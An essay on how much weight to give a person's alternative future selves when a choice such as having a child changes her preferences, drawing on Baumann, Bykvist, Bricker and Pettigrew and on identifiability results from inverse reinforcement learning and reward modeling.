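# How Much Weight to Give a Person's Alternative Future Selves

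## Choices that decide which preferences a person will have

Some large decisions, such as having a child, emigrating or changing career, change what a person will want afterwards. This makes it hard to apply the ordinary advice to find out what you want and pick the option that gives you the most of it. Philosophers have written about such cases since at least 1980, mostly as a problem about prudence and well-being. Anyone choosing for the person's good has to ask how well each of her possible future selves would fare, judged by that self's own preferences, and how much weight each self should get.

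Baumann's *What Will Be Best for Me?* (2018) sets out the problem through Simone, who must decide whether to have a child. She knows that her preferences will change to fit whichever choice she makes, and that she will be happy either way. If she has a child, she will become a woman, C, who strongly prefers having children to not having them. If she does not, she will become a woman, N, who strongly prefers a childless life.

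Baumann sets aside moral questions, including the child's interests, and assumes that Simone can foresee both sets of preferences. (The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that nobody in her position could know what motherhood would be like, but that is a different difficulty.) Baumann also sets aside Simone's present preferences, on the ground that she is asking on behalf of the woman who will live with the result. This is open to dispute, but a doubter can simply suppose that Simone is young and has never given children much thought. Even then, she is unlike a shopper who has no preferences between brands of vinegar, because she has two sets of preferences that conflict. Baumann concludes that there is probably no fact about which choice is better for her.

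### Self-confirming and self-defeating choices

Simone's choice is self-confirming, because either option produces a self who prefers it. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) describes a marriage case with the opposite pattern. A man knows that he will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) explains why. Marrying would give him perfectionist ideas that his own marriage would fail to meet, while staying single would keep his standards low enough for marriage to look attractive. A choice of this kind is self-defeating. Some writers call the two kinds "self-reinforcing" and "self-frustrating". Both of Simone's options satisfy the rule "do what you'll be glad you did", but neither of the bachelor's does.

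Bykvist writes both patterns as small grids of numbers. A positive number stands for liking a life, a negative number for disliking it, and zero for neutrality. The self-confirming grid models a philosopher who is choosing between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who would come to prefer whichever life he took up.

| Case | Whose attitude | Towards life 1 | Towards life 2 |
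| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Career | the self living life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Career | the self living life 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Marriage | the self living life 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Marriage | the self living life 2 | 8 | 6 |

Each row shows one self's preferences, and in both cases the two selves disagree about which life is better. Bykvist thinks what counts is how a person feels about a life while leading it. That would mean comparing 0 with 8 in the career case, and −2 with 6 in the marriage case. But the two numbers in each pair come from different selves, and in setting up the grids Bykvist is careful not to assume that the same number stands for the same strength of liking in both.

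So the two kinds of choice feel very different to the person making them but need the same comparison. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) illustrates this with a cafeteria that offers two menus. The first includes a pill that makes the diner love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and its dessert is the sorbet. The second includes a pill that makes her hate lemon sorbet and hate the ice cream slightly less, and its dessert is the ice cream. Whichever menu she takes, she will prefer ice cream to sorbet. The second menu gives her the dessert she will then prefer, but it is obviously the wrong one to order, since she will hate what she is eating.

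The menus are easy to compare because one diner likes her dessert and the other dislikes hers. Baumann accepts coarse comparisons like this. Joining the French Foreign Legion would make him miserable and carrying on with civilian life would not, so he doesn't need a precise measurement to see which is better for him. Simone can't rely on a coarse comparison, because C and N are both well pleased with their lives. She needs to know whether one of them is better off than the other, and by how much.

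### Alternative selves and successive selves

C and N are alternative future selves, people with different preferences whom Simone could become. Only one of them will ever exist. They are easy to confuse with successive selves, which are the same person at different times. Bricker (1980) discusses both in *Prudence* and distinguishes between them.

Bricker's example of successive selves is a man who achieves all the goals he set himself in youth, then looks back in old age with disgust at what he regards as vain pursuits. His life went well by the preferences he had when young but was a waste by those he had when old. Bricker holds that neither set of preferences should decide alone, and that a theory of prudence has to merge the preferences held at different times into one "timeless" ranking. This ranking is a compromise that may not match what the man wanted at any point in his life.

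Some of these conflicts are only apparent. A diner ordering a huge meal wants dessert now but won't want it by the time it arrives. If his wish is conditional on still feeling like dessert then, his earlier and later selves agree. Bykvist applies the same reasoning to the bachelor. If he wants to be married only as long as he would go on wanting it, he will drop the wish once he learns that he wouldn't. But a bachelor who thinks marriage is sacred will still want to marry, because his ideal doesn't depend on his continuing to hold it. Full information therefore resolves only some of the conflicts.

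Even if the merging works, Bricker points out that a person cannot just be told to do whatever best satisfies his timeless preferences. The instruction would be circular, because his acts help to determine which timeless preferences he ends up with. Bricker represents this with a "life-tree", in which each fork is a moment at which the person could have acted differently, and each path from the trunk to the tip of a branch is one complete possible life. Merging the young man's preferences with the old man's takes place along a single path, whereas comparing C with N means comparing two. Bricker counts how to compare paths among the chief problems for any account of prudence. Baumann calls this inter-world comparison.

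Comparing C with N is peculiar in ways that comparing successive selves is not. The disgusted old man may remember his youth badly or judge it unfairly, but he has lived both before and after the change, whereas nobody will ever remember having been both C and N. An earlier self can also make sacrifices for a later one, as when a woman of thirty saves for her retirement at seventy. Nothing C gives up can benefit N, because if C exists, N does not.

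The most similar problem is the old one in economics of comparing how well off two different people are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* notes that both tasks require comparing values between minds that are inaccessible to one another. The parallel holds for measurement. But unlike C and N, two people who are alive at the same time can talk and bargain with each other, and an observer can see what each will give up to get something from the other.

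### What a utility function leaves open

Economists and decision theorists represent a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. They use gambles to make the gaps between the numbers meaningful too. Pettigrew describes the standard method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

C would rank three outcomes in this order, from best to worst: having a child and working part-time, having a child and working full-time, and having no child. We assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. To find her utility for the middle outcome, we offer her a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until she has no preference. If this happens when the gamble gives her a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome, her utility for the middle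 one is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The choice of 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best was arbitrary. If we assign them 20 and 120 instead, the same indifference gives the middle outcome a utility of 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20 = 90. Each utility on the new scale is the old one multiplied by 100, plus 20. A gamble's value is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so it changes in the same way, and whichever of two gambles had the higher value before still does. The same is true if we multiply by any positive number and add any number, so any such scale represents C's preferences just as well as the original.

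This does no harm while C is the only person under discussion. But suppose N's childless life gets 0.8 on her own 0-to-1 scale, and C will be a mother who works full-time. C seems slightly worse off than N on the first scale, where she has 0.7, and far better off on the second, where she has 90, even though neither woman's preferences have changed.

A comparison therefore needs two further conventions for each self. The *unit* is the size of one step of her utility on a scale common to both selves, and the *zero* is the level on that common scale from which her utility starts:

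welfare on the common scale = unit × utility + zero

Both depend on the utility function one starts from, so if someone multiplies C's utilities by ten, C's unit must shrink to a tenth of its size.

Measuring each self's welfare on the common scale still leaves open how much that welfare should count, which is the self's *importance weight*. It is natural to give C and N the same importance weight, since each of them would be Simone, but someone might think that a future self who kept more of Simone's present character and values had a stronger claim. The importance weight multiplied by the unit is the *effective weight*, which is the number used in the decision.

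### Two tasks for which someone needs the weight

A friend or doctor advising Simone also needs these numbers, as does an AI system acting on her behalf. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew's Open for Debate blog post restating the problem for general readers, also discusses governments deciding which interventions in people's lives are legitimate and societies trying to shape the far future. All of them face one or both of two tasks.

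One task is Simone's own choice of which self will exist, and the result depends heavily on each woman's zero. If the two women have equal importance weights, and each has a unit of 100 and a zero of 0, N's welfare is 80 and C's is 70, so Simone should stay childless. If C's zero is raised to 20, her welfare becomes 90, so Simone should become C. When the importance weights are unequal, adding the same amount to both women's welfare can reverse the result, so the common scale must also have a meaningful zero.

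The other task is to plan for possible future selves when nobody can now change how likely each one is. People's values often change without their choosing it, and Pettigrew mentions serious illness, a shift in the surrounding culture, and growing older as causes. One of his characters, Fernando, can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension payments to charity once he retires, but he expects that by then he would rather the money went to his children. Fernando has a fair idea of what he will prefer, but often people know only how likely they are to have various preferences.

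Suppose, changing Baumann's story, that Simone has applied to adopt and an agency will decide. She thinks it equally likely to say yes or no. Meanwhile, she could use her savings to buy a flat near a good school, which C would value at 0.9 and N at 0.5, or put them into a fund for long journeys, which C would value at 0.7 and N at 0.8. The flat is 0.2 better for C and 0.3 worse for N. At even odds, Simone should buy the flat only if C's effective weight is more than one and a half times N's. If C were three times as likely as N, C's effective weight would only have to be more than half of N's.

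The zeros no longer matter, because raising C's zero adds the same amount to the value of the flat and the travel fund. Only the ratio of the two effective weights affects the choice. How an effective weight divides into its parts doesn't matter in this task either. Suppose one adviser thinks that N's welfare should count for half as much, and another thinks that each step of N's utility is half as large. The first is making a claim about ethics and the second about measurement, but they will give Simone the same advice about her savings.

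Where the weights could come from depends partly on what we can learn from the evidence. A quantity is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if ideal, unlimited data of that kind would fix it uniquely. C's 0.7, the position of the middle outcome between her worst and her best, is identifiable from her choices between gambles, but her unit and zero are not, because she would choose the same way whatever they were. They could still be real. Pettigrew thinks strength of desire is a real feature of a mind, and that gambles measure it about as fallibly as a thermometer measures heat. On that view, there could be a truth about C's unit even if her choices don't determine it. Baumann's doubt about Simone goes further, because he supposes that she already knows everything there is to know.

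## Why the future selves' behaviour does not fix the weight

Suppose an adviser wants to know how much weight to give C and how much to give N, and has a complete record of what each woman would choose from every possible set of options, including gambles. These records determine each woman's utility function up to the choice of scale, but they don't determine the zeros or the effective weights, except that the weights must be positive.

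Rohin Shah makes a similar idealisation in *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post on whether an AI system could infer a utility function that captures what humans care about from their behaviour. Shah assumes that researchers can put a person into any simulated environment, with fake memories of her life so far, and watch what she does. A reader objected in the comments that different life experiences give a person different values, so the experiments could never yield one consistent utility function. Shah replied that anyone who believes this has a good reason to think the search for a person's true utility function is doomed. An adviser can accept the reader's point and fit one utility function to C and another to N, but he then has to combine them, and the records don't determine how.

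### The argument step by step

The adviser scores a plan by adding up what it does for each self who might exist, allowing for how likely she is and how much she counts:

score = Σ pᵢ (kᵢuᵢ + zᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the chance that self i will exist if Simone adopts the plan, uᵢ is what the plan gives that self on her own utility scale, kᵢ is her effective weight and zᵢ is her zero. (If the selves have different importance weights, zᵢ is the zero multiplied by the importance weight.)

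C is already a mother and is choosing between two jobs. Multiplying her utilities by a positive k and adding z does not change which job she picks, just as moving her from the 0-to-1 scale to the 20-to-120 scale did not. Every entry in C's record would therefore be the same whatever her weight and zero were, and the same reasoning applies to N.

The adviser could learn something about the relative weights of C and N from a choice that traded C's utility against N's. Neither record contains such a choice, because each self chooses only among things that can happen to that self. The combined record therefore fits every pair of positive weights and every pair of zero points equally well.

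The last step is to find two settings of these numbers under which different plans are best. A method that uses only the record must give the same advice under both, so if either setting could be the true one, the method could be wrong.

Some changes to the four numbers leave the ranking of the scores unchanged. Multiplying both weights and both zeros by the same positive number rescales every score, and adding the same amount to both zeros shifts every score by that amount, because the chances add up to one. That leaves two unknowns, the ratio of the weights and the gap between the zeros. With n possible selves, there are 2(n − 1) unknowns.

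A person's willingness to take risks does not settle how much weight each future self should get. Pettigrew quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who thought that if a man had risked his life to get a university education, this was a reasonably sure sign that the education was very important to him. The risk does show that the education mattered a great deal to him compared with staying alive without it, but this compares two gaps within one man's utility function. To conclude that education mattered more to him than to a neighbour who stayed at home, we would have to assume that staying alive mattered equally to both.

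### Creating a self

Suppose C's life as a mother would be worth 0.8 on her own scale, and N's childless life would be worth 0.6 on hers. With both weights at 1 and both zeros at 0, Simone should have the child. If we double N's unit, N's welfare becomes 1.2 and Simone should stay childless. The verdict changes once N's effective weight is more than four thirds of C's. Raising N's zero by 0.3 would also change it, since N's welfare would then be 0.9. Neither change would make either woman behave differently at any point in her life.

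One of Pettigrew's examples is just as sensitive to the weight. Aneri is deciding whether to become a police officer or a conservation officer. Her present self gives police work a utility of 3 and conservation work a utility of 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will give police work a 10, whereas conservation work would leave her values unchanged. Pettigrew stipulates that all these utilities are on one scale. If her present self gets a weight of α and her future self gets 1 − α, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation work scores 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7.

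If we halve the unit of the police officer she would become, her 10 becomes a 5, police work scores 5 − 2α, and Aneri should choose conservation work as long as her present self has any weight. The advice depends on the stipulation about scales at least as much as on α.

### Providing for selves who may or may not exist

The other task uses the version in which an adoption agency will decide whether Simone becomes a mother, and the odds are even. She has 100 in savings and must divide it now between two locked accounts. One pays only for bringing up a child and the other only for long journeys, so whichever woman she becomes will have a use for only one of them. Each woman's utility, on her own scale, is the square root of the money she can use.

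If Simone puts x into C's account, the part of the score that depends on x is

½ k_C √x + ½ k_N √(100 − x)

She should keep moving money into C's account until the last pound does as much good there as it would in N's. This happens when k_C/√x = k_N/√(100 − x), so the ratio of C's account to N's should equal the ratio of the squares of their weights. She should split the money 50/50 if the weights are equal, and 80/20 in C's favour if C's weight is twice N's, because the ratio is then 4 to 1.

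The table puts both tasks together. Each row fits everything that C and N would ever do.

| C's weight | N's weight | C's zero | N's zero | Welfare of C | Welfare of N | Better life | Savings for C / N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | C | 50 / 50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | N | 20 / 80 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | C | 80 / 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | N | 50 / 50 |
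| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | C | 20 / 80 |

In the last row, Simone should become C if she can choose, but put most of her savings aside for N if she can't. These two recommendations are consistent because C starts from a higher level, while N gets more out of each further improvement.

Getting the weights wrong is less serious in the savings case, where an error by a factor of two costs Simone the equivalent of a tenth of her savings. If the right ratio is 2 and she splits her money evenly, she does as well as she would have with 90% of the money divided correctly. The same is true if the right ratio is 1 and she splits it 80/20. The choice between lives has no intermediate option, so a small error near the tipping point is enough to change the choice.

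### When the zeros cancel

When we subtract one plan's score from another's, each self's zero is multiplied by how much that self's chance of existing differs between the plans. This is why the zeros drop out of the savings case but count in full when Simone chooses for herself. In an intermediate case, such as a course of fertility treatment that raised C's chance of existing from 0.3 to 0.5, a fifth of the gap between the zeros would count.

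Pettigrew works through a related calculation in chapter 8 of *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He first considers two people who exist whichever option we choose. Adding a constant to the second person's utilities adds the same amount to the value of every option, so the ranking stays the same and we only need to fix the units. But in Pettigrew's framework, different states of the world can contain different selves. He shows that we can always reverse the ranking by adding one suitable constant to the utilities of Aneri the police officer and another to those of Aneri the conservation officer. He concludes that we must fix the zeros as well as the units.

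That is right for Aneri's choice of career and Simone's choice about children, but in the savings case the ratio of the weights is enough. Different states contain different selves there too, but the chance of each state is the same under every plan.

### Letting each self change back

Some large choices are reversible. Bykvist's philosopher could take up the fiddle in Sweden and later apply for a post in Oxford. But when a choice is self-confirming, both selves stay where they are even if they can switch. Their staying doesn't show which life is better, because we already knew that each would prefer the life they had.

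We could try to measure how strongly each self prefers his own life by how much money he would refuse to leave it. Suppose the fiddler would refuse anything up to £50,000 to go back to Oxford, and the philosopher would refuse only up to £20,000 to leave for Sweden. These sums aren't comparable, because each also depends on how much that self values money. A fiddler who has stopped caring about money might turn down £50,000 even if he only slightly preferred his life in Sweden.

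Economists who estimate preferences from choices face the same decision about what to hold fixed. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) explains that analysts usually fix the size of the random element in people's choices and estimate everything else relative to it. They can instead fix the coefficient on cost at −1, which turns the other coefficients into sums of money. The two versions are equivalent, so they fit the data equally well. Using pounds as the common unit for the fiddler and the philosopher means assuming that a pound is worth the same to both.

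Self-defeating choices can keep a person changing course without showing how much weight each future self should get. Bykvist's bachelor might marry, come to prefer being single, divorce, and then want to marry again. Each decision comes from the preferences he has at the time and shows only what he wants next. If he eventually stops switching, he will be acting on the preferences he has after several marriages, which need not match those of either self we wanted to compare.

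### Learning from people who took the other path

A more basic difficulty is that half of the evidence will never exist, because if Simone becomes C, nobody will ever observe N. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies how far unlimited data on an agent's behaviour can determine its reward function, which gives a number to each step the agent might take and so serves as a utility function for sequences of steps. The paper proves that the paths an agent follows place no constraint on the rewards of steps it could never reach. If a perfectly rational agent could have reached a place but never visited it, the agent's behaviour shows only that going there would not have been better by its own reward function.

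Simone could instead look at women who had children and women who did not, and treat them as stand-ins for C and N. But women who expected to enjoy motherhood are more likely to have become mothers, and this selection means that mothers' preferences may be a poor guide to those Simone would acquire. The women's behaviour also depends on their circumstances, not only their preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel and plan their days, warns that a reward function fitted to behaviour can reflect beliefs, constraints and selection. In one of its examples, an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare.

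Suppose the adoption agency has more good applicants than children and draws lots, which removes selection. Comparing the women who won with those who lost would then give a fair estimate of how motherhood changes a typical applicant's preferences, and a reliable utility function for each group. But the winners still choose among things that can happen to mothers, and the losers among things that can happen to women without children, so their choices, like those of C and N, don't put the two utility functions on a common scale.

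The same gap appears in the human preference data that companies use to train AI systems. *ResponseRank* (2025), which describes how to learn how strongly people prefer one response to another, notes that utilities are comparable only between items that the training comparisons connect. If people compare poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code, the data provide no basis for comparing the two.

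Observing more people helps to identify what they want when they all want the same thing. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) combine the behaviour of many imperfect demonstrators, each of whom rules out some of the candidate reward functions. They prove that the set of remaining candidates can only shrink as the data grow. This works because all the demonstrators share one true reward function, which they pursue with different degrees of success. C and N, by contrast, have different utility functions, and neither is imperfectly pursuing the other's.

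Other datasets combine comparisons from several types of user without recording which type made each one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that no algorithm can reliably learn from such data how the options rank by their average reward across users, even if there are only two types. Simone's adviser has labelled records, so he can estimate C's and N's utility functions separately. But he still needs to know how large a step on one scale is compared with a step on the other.

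### Reading strength from inconsistency

The most promising escape uses the fact that people aren't perfectly consistent. Someone who faces the same choice many times will usually pick the option she prefers, but not always, and she will make fewer slips when she cares more about the difference. Economists often describe this with the logit model, in which

log-odds of choosing a over b = sensitivity × (u(a) − u(b))

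Sensitivity measures how closely a person's choices follow her utilities. At zero she chooses at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably she picks the better option.

Suppose C and N each face many choices between options that differ by 0.2 on their own scales. C picks the better option 73 per cent of the time and N picks it 88 per cent of the time. The log-odds are about 1 for C and 2 for N, so a given step on their own scales influences N's choices twice as much as C's. One might naturally infer that N's steps are twice as large. With equal importance weights, the ratio would then be 2 in N's favour, and Simone should split her savings 20/80.

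The inference assumes that C and N are equally noisy. The data fit just as well if their steps are the same size and N is twice as careful, in which case the split should be 50/50. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) contains a short proof. Multiplying every utility by a positive number and dividing the sensitivity by the same number leaves their product, and therefore every choice probability, unchanged. Adding a constant to every utility also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. So even if we assume equal noise, we get only the ratio of the units, which is enough for dividing the savings but not for choosing between the lives.

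For a single person, the same paper gives the sensitivity a definite meaning by setting the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. Doing this for both C and N would assume that the distance from worst to best is the same for each, which needs a separate argument.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a similar result for a model in which noise varies between items. Multiplying both the rewards and the noise by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged. The paper solves this by adding a different kind of evidence, judgements about single responses that serve as anchors.

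C and N may not be equally noisy. If C had a two-year-old and was choosing things on a website at midnight, short of sleep, she would make more mistakes than N. Using this method, we would take those mistakes as a sign that she cared less about what she was choosing, and so give her welfare less weight because she was tired.

Recent work on choice gives further reasons for doubt. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) discusses models in which the randomness in a choice also depends on how hard the options are to compare. A person may make more mistakes choosing between two jobs that differ on ten dimensions than between two that differ only in pay, even if the gap in utility is the same. If motherhood brings more of these complicated choices, C's choices will look noisier for reasons unrelated to the strength of her preferences. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that comparison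 probabilities alone cannot separate a person's rewards from her attention and her bias towards a default option. If she chooses each option about half the time, she may be indifferent, or she may have failed to notice an important difference. When her attention varies between questions, the standard method can even get the order of her preferences wrong.

Skalse and colleagues point out that a noisy chooser reveals more than a perfectly consistent one, because how often she makes mistakes indicates how strongly she prefers one option to another. They add that this depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the same thing. So the method requires an assumption about how C and N make mistakes, as well as the assumption that they make them equally often.

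Other outward signs of strong desire have the same weakness. Pettigrew notes that wanting something more strongly leads to stronger hope and deeper disappointment. We could compare how disappointed C and N look when they don't get what they want, but only if we assumed that both women show their feelings to the same degree.

### Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning concerned with inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Researchers in this field have proved many results about what behaviour can and cannot reveal. Most of these results do not support the argument about C and N, because they concern ambiguities that further observation or a better model of the agent could remove.

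Skalse and colleagues give the most useful general test. Behaviour is nearly always consistent with several reward functions, but this is harmless if all of them lead to the same result in the intended application. An AI system that only had to help C with her daily life would pass the test, because the same actions are best under every version of her utility function. A system that had to use the same data to choose between C's life and N's, or to divide money between them, would fail, as the rows of the table show.

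Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes all the reward functions under which a given way of behaving would be optimal. There are usually many. One that gives every outcome the same reward always fits, because no action could then be a mistake. Much of this ambiguity comes from seeing the agent in only one environment. A mouse that always turns left in a maze might like what is on the left or dislike what is on the right, and rearranging the maze would help show which.

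Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an experimenter who can design the environments freely needs only a small number of them to remove all of this "experimental" ambiguity. The remaining "representational" ambiguity is the freedom to choose a scale's unit and zero. They call it superficial, since the agent behaves the same whether its rewards are in dollars or cents.

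This superficial ambiguity is the one at issue for Simone. It is harmless with one agent, because whoever uses the reward function only has to keep to one unit. With two agents, someone has to add an amount in C's units to an amount in N's, and the result depends on the conversion rate. Even if the adviser could run every experiment that Amin and Singh allow on both women, he would end up with exactly the two utility functions that the argument granted him at the start.

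Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, deal with a different ambiguity, between what an agent gets now and what it expects later. They assume an agent whose choices are noisy in a specific way, and show that its behaviour in one environment determines its reward function except for one free number per state. A parent who takes a dull job near a good school might like the job, or might put up with it for what comes afterwards. We can determine the reward function up to an added constant if we observe the agent acting on it under two different rates of discounting the future, or in two sufficiently different environments.

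This theorem seems to recover the unit only because Cao and colleagues assume that the amount of noise is known. In their formula, doubling the noise and the values of all the states doubles the reward. This is the assumption of equal noise again, though it does no harm in their setting. The adviser also cannot treat C and N as the two observations that the theorem requires, because it requires one reward function observed in two settings, and C and N have different reward functions.

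The freedom to choose each woman's zero also has a counterpart in this literature, called potential shaping. It adds to the reward for each step an amount that depends on where the agent arrives, and subtracts one that depends on where it started the step. With suitable discounting, these amounts cancel along any path, except for one that depends on the path's starting point. The value of every plan available from that point changes by the same amount, so the agent behaves as before. If C's life and N's life have separate starting points with no route between them, the leftover amounts can differ, which has the same effect as giving the two women different zeros.

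Skalse and colleagues show that comparing complete paths with different starting points would tie the leftover amounts together. The only shaping left would be the kind that adds the same amount at every start. For Simone, that would mean comparing C's whole life with N's, and neither woman's behaviour within her own life provides that comparison.

People make systematic mistakes, so their behaviour depends on both what they want and how they plan. Any reward function can account for any behaviour when combined with some way of planning, however strange. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that the person wants nothing and does what she does regardless. The explanation that she wants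 the exact opposite of what she seems to want, and plans as badly as possible, is about as simple as the sensible one.

The argument about weights starts with C's utility function as given, and this doubt is about that function itself, so resolving it would still leave the weights open. Armstrong and Mindermann set aside the rescaling of rewards as "unproblematic" because it doesn't change an agent's order of preference. But they also conclude that inferring what people want requires "normative assumptions" that observation alone cannot supply, and this does apply to the escape through noise. The claim that C and N are equally careful is such an assumption, because how careful they are is part of how they plan.

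Most later work extends these results without addressing the comparison between agents. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also analyse what happens when the assumed link between preferences and behaviour is wrong, which they think is nearly always the case for humans. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) connects the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues studied with older results in econometrics. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to much more general sets of states and actions. In both 2026 papers, potential shaping is still the main thing that behaviour does not determine.

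Work on several agents comes closer. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) gives each player a separate set of reward functions that fit the behaviour, and aims for something weaker than recovering the exact reward. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers agents who care about one another's rewards. Even if the observer knows how altruistic each agent is, one agent's rewards can remain partly ambiguous until the observer has determined the others'. But players in a game can help or hurt one another, so a player who gives something up for another shows how she weighs the other's interests against her own, whereas C can't give anything up for N.

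Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, accept that the data may leave many candidates. Their method measures the resulting loss in performance and picks the option that does best in the worst case. For Simone's choice between lives, the candidates include every positive ratio of weights and every gap between zeros. Whichever life she chose, some of them would make it a mistake, and there is no limit to how bad the mistake could be. To use the worst case as a guide, someone would first have to decide which weights and zeros were reasonable, and C's and N's behaviour does not show which ones are.

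## What the present person's own choice reveals

C and N can never trade with each other, but Simone has to choose between them. Only she has both lives as options, and in choosing she acts on some view of how much each woman's welfare counts. Her adviser could try to infer that view from her choice.

If she simply decides to have the child, he learns very little. Suppose again that C's life would be worth 0.8 on her own scale and N's would be worth 0.6 on hers. The decision shows only that

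0.8k_C + z_C > 0.6k_N + z_N

and a huge range of weights and zeros satisfies this. He can learn more by asking what it would take to change her mind. Since only the ratio of the weights and the gap between the zeros matter, he can set C's weight to 1 and her zero to 0, and look for N's weight k and zero z.

Simone says she would be exactly torn if staying childless came with enough money to raise N's life from 0.6 to 0.7. Since C's life is at 0.8, this gives 0.8 = 0.7k + z. The adviser then asks how good C's life would have to be for her to be torn again if the money raised N's life to 0.8. If she answers 0.95, then 0.95 = 0.8k + z. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.15 = 0.1k, so k is 1.5 and z is −0.25. Simone therefore gives a step on N's scale one and a half times the weight of an equal step on C's, but she treats a life at 0 on N's scale as equal to −0.25 on C's.

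The adviser could not have got these numbers from C's or N's behaviour. But he can rely on them only if Simone's answers depend solely on how C and N would fare. If she also likes the idea of being a mother, apart from how happy C would be, her answers will reflect that too. A fixed liking worth 0.1 on C's scale affects her answers in the same way as a zero that is 0.1 higher. The adviser would still get the ratio of 1.5 right, because it comes from the difference between two answers, but he would get the gap between the zeros wrong. He would also make errors if Simone misjudged the lives. For example, if she overestimated how much the money would do for N, he would get N's weight wrong.

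### Beliefs and weights multiply each other

Beliefs cause more trouble when Simone doesn't know which woman she will become. Suppose the adoption agency is still deciding, and the adviser sees her divide her savings 80/20 in C's favour. With even odds, that is the right split if C's weight is twice N's. It is also the right split if Simone thinks the agency is four times as likely to say yes as no, and gives C half of N's weight. What determines the split is

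odds of becoming C × (C's weight ÷ N's weight)

which is 1 × 2 in one case and 4 × ½ in the other. If the agency then announced that the odds were even, a Simone of the first kind would leave her savings alone, while one of the second kind would switch to 20/80.

Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. A state is a way the world might turn out, and utility is state-dependent when the same prize is worth more in one state than in another. For example, an umbrella is worth more if it rains. The problem arose from attempts to measure people's beliefs by watching them bet. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices obey certain rules acts as if she were maximising expected utility. Her choices also reveal a single set of probabilities, but only if we assume that a prize has the same utility in every state.

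Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows why that assumption matters. Suppose a person is indifferent between winning a prize if some event happens and winning it if the event doesn't happen. We can conclude that she thinks the event is as likely as not only if the prize is worth the same to her either way. She would be just as indifferent if she gave the event a one-in-three chance and the prize were worth twice as much to her when it happened.

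Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane make the same point with currencies, in an example that Baccelli adapts. A dollar will be worth one pound if the event happens and two pounds if it doesn't. Someone who is indifferent between betting pounds on the event and betting pounds against it will want twice as many dollars for a win on the event as for a win against it. Her bets in pounds imply that she gives the event a probability of a half, but her bets in dollars imply a third. The economist Edi Karni describes the assumption of a constant utility as a convention with no consequences for behaviour.

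The convention is often harmless, because a pound is worth about the same to most people whether or not it rains. Simone's adviser can't use it, because his two states are her becoming C and her becoming N, and assuming that money is worth the same in both would amount to assuming the ratio he is trying to find. He also can't say that the two explanations of her 80/20 split are only different descriptions of one state of mind. *Realism and representations in decision theory*, a draft paper on what such models imply about people's minds, argues that representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. A woman who expects to become C and cares more about N is in a different state of mind from one who has no idea which she will become and cares more about C.

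### Evidence that separates belief from weight

The simplest remedy is to ask Simone what odds she gives. Economists who want to derive everything from choices rule out such reports, but an adviser has no reason to. If he distrusts her answer, he can infer the odds from certain kinds of choices. Drèze, an economist who first worked on the problem in a 1958 doctoral thesis, describes two kinds, those that let the person change the odds and those that depend on new information about the odds.

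Drèze's example is a sailor about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores with a storm building. The sailor may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that breaks the mast. We can't separate his probabilities from his utilities by looking at his bets on these outcomes. But he could take on a volunteer crew, which would make a broken mast less likely relative to minor damage, or wait for tomorrow's forecast, which would change his chance of meeting the storm. Neither option is enough alone, because there are three states to compare, but Drèze shows that the sailor's preferences about the crew and the forecast together can determine his probabilities and the relative units of his utilities.

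Simone has only two states, so one piece of information is enough. Suppose the agency is about to send her an interim report, and its records show that half of all such reports are favourable. The adviser asks how much money paid into C's account after an unfavourable report would be worth as much to her as £1 paid in after a favourable one. She says £4. C gets the money in both cases, so C's weight cancels out, and her answer shows only that she thinks she is four times as likely to become C after a favourable report as after an unfavourable one.

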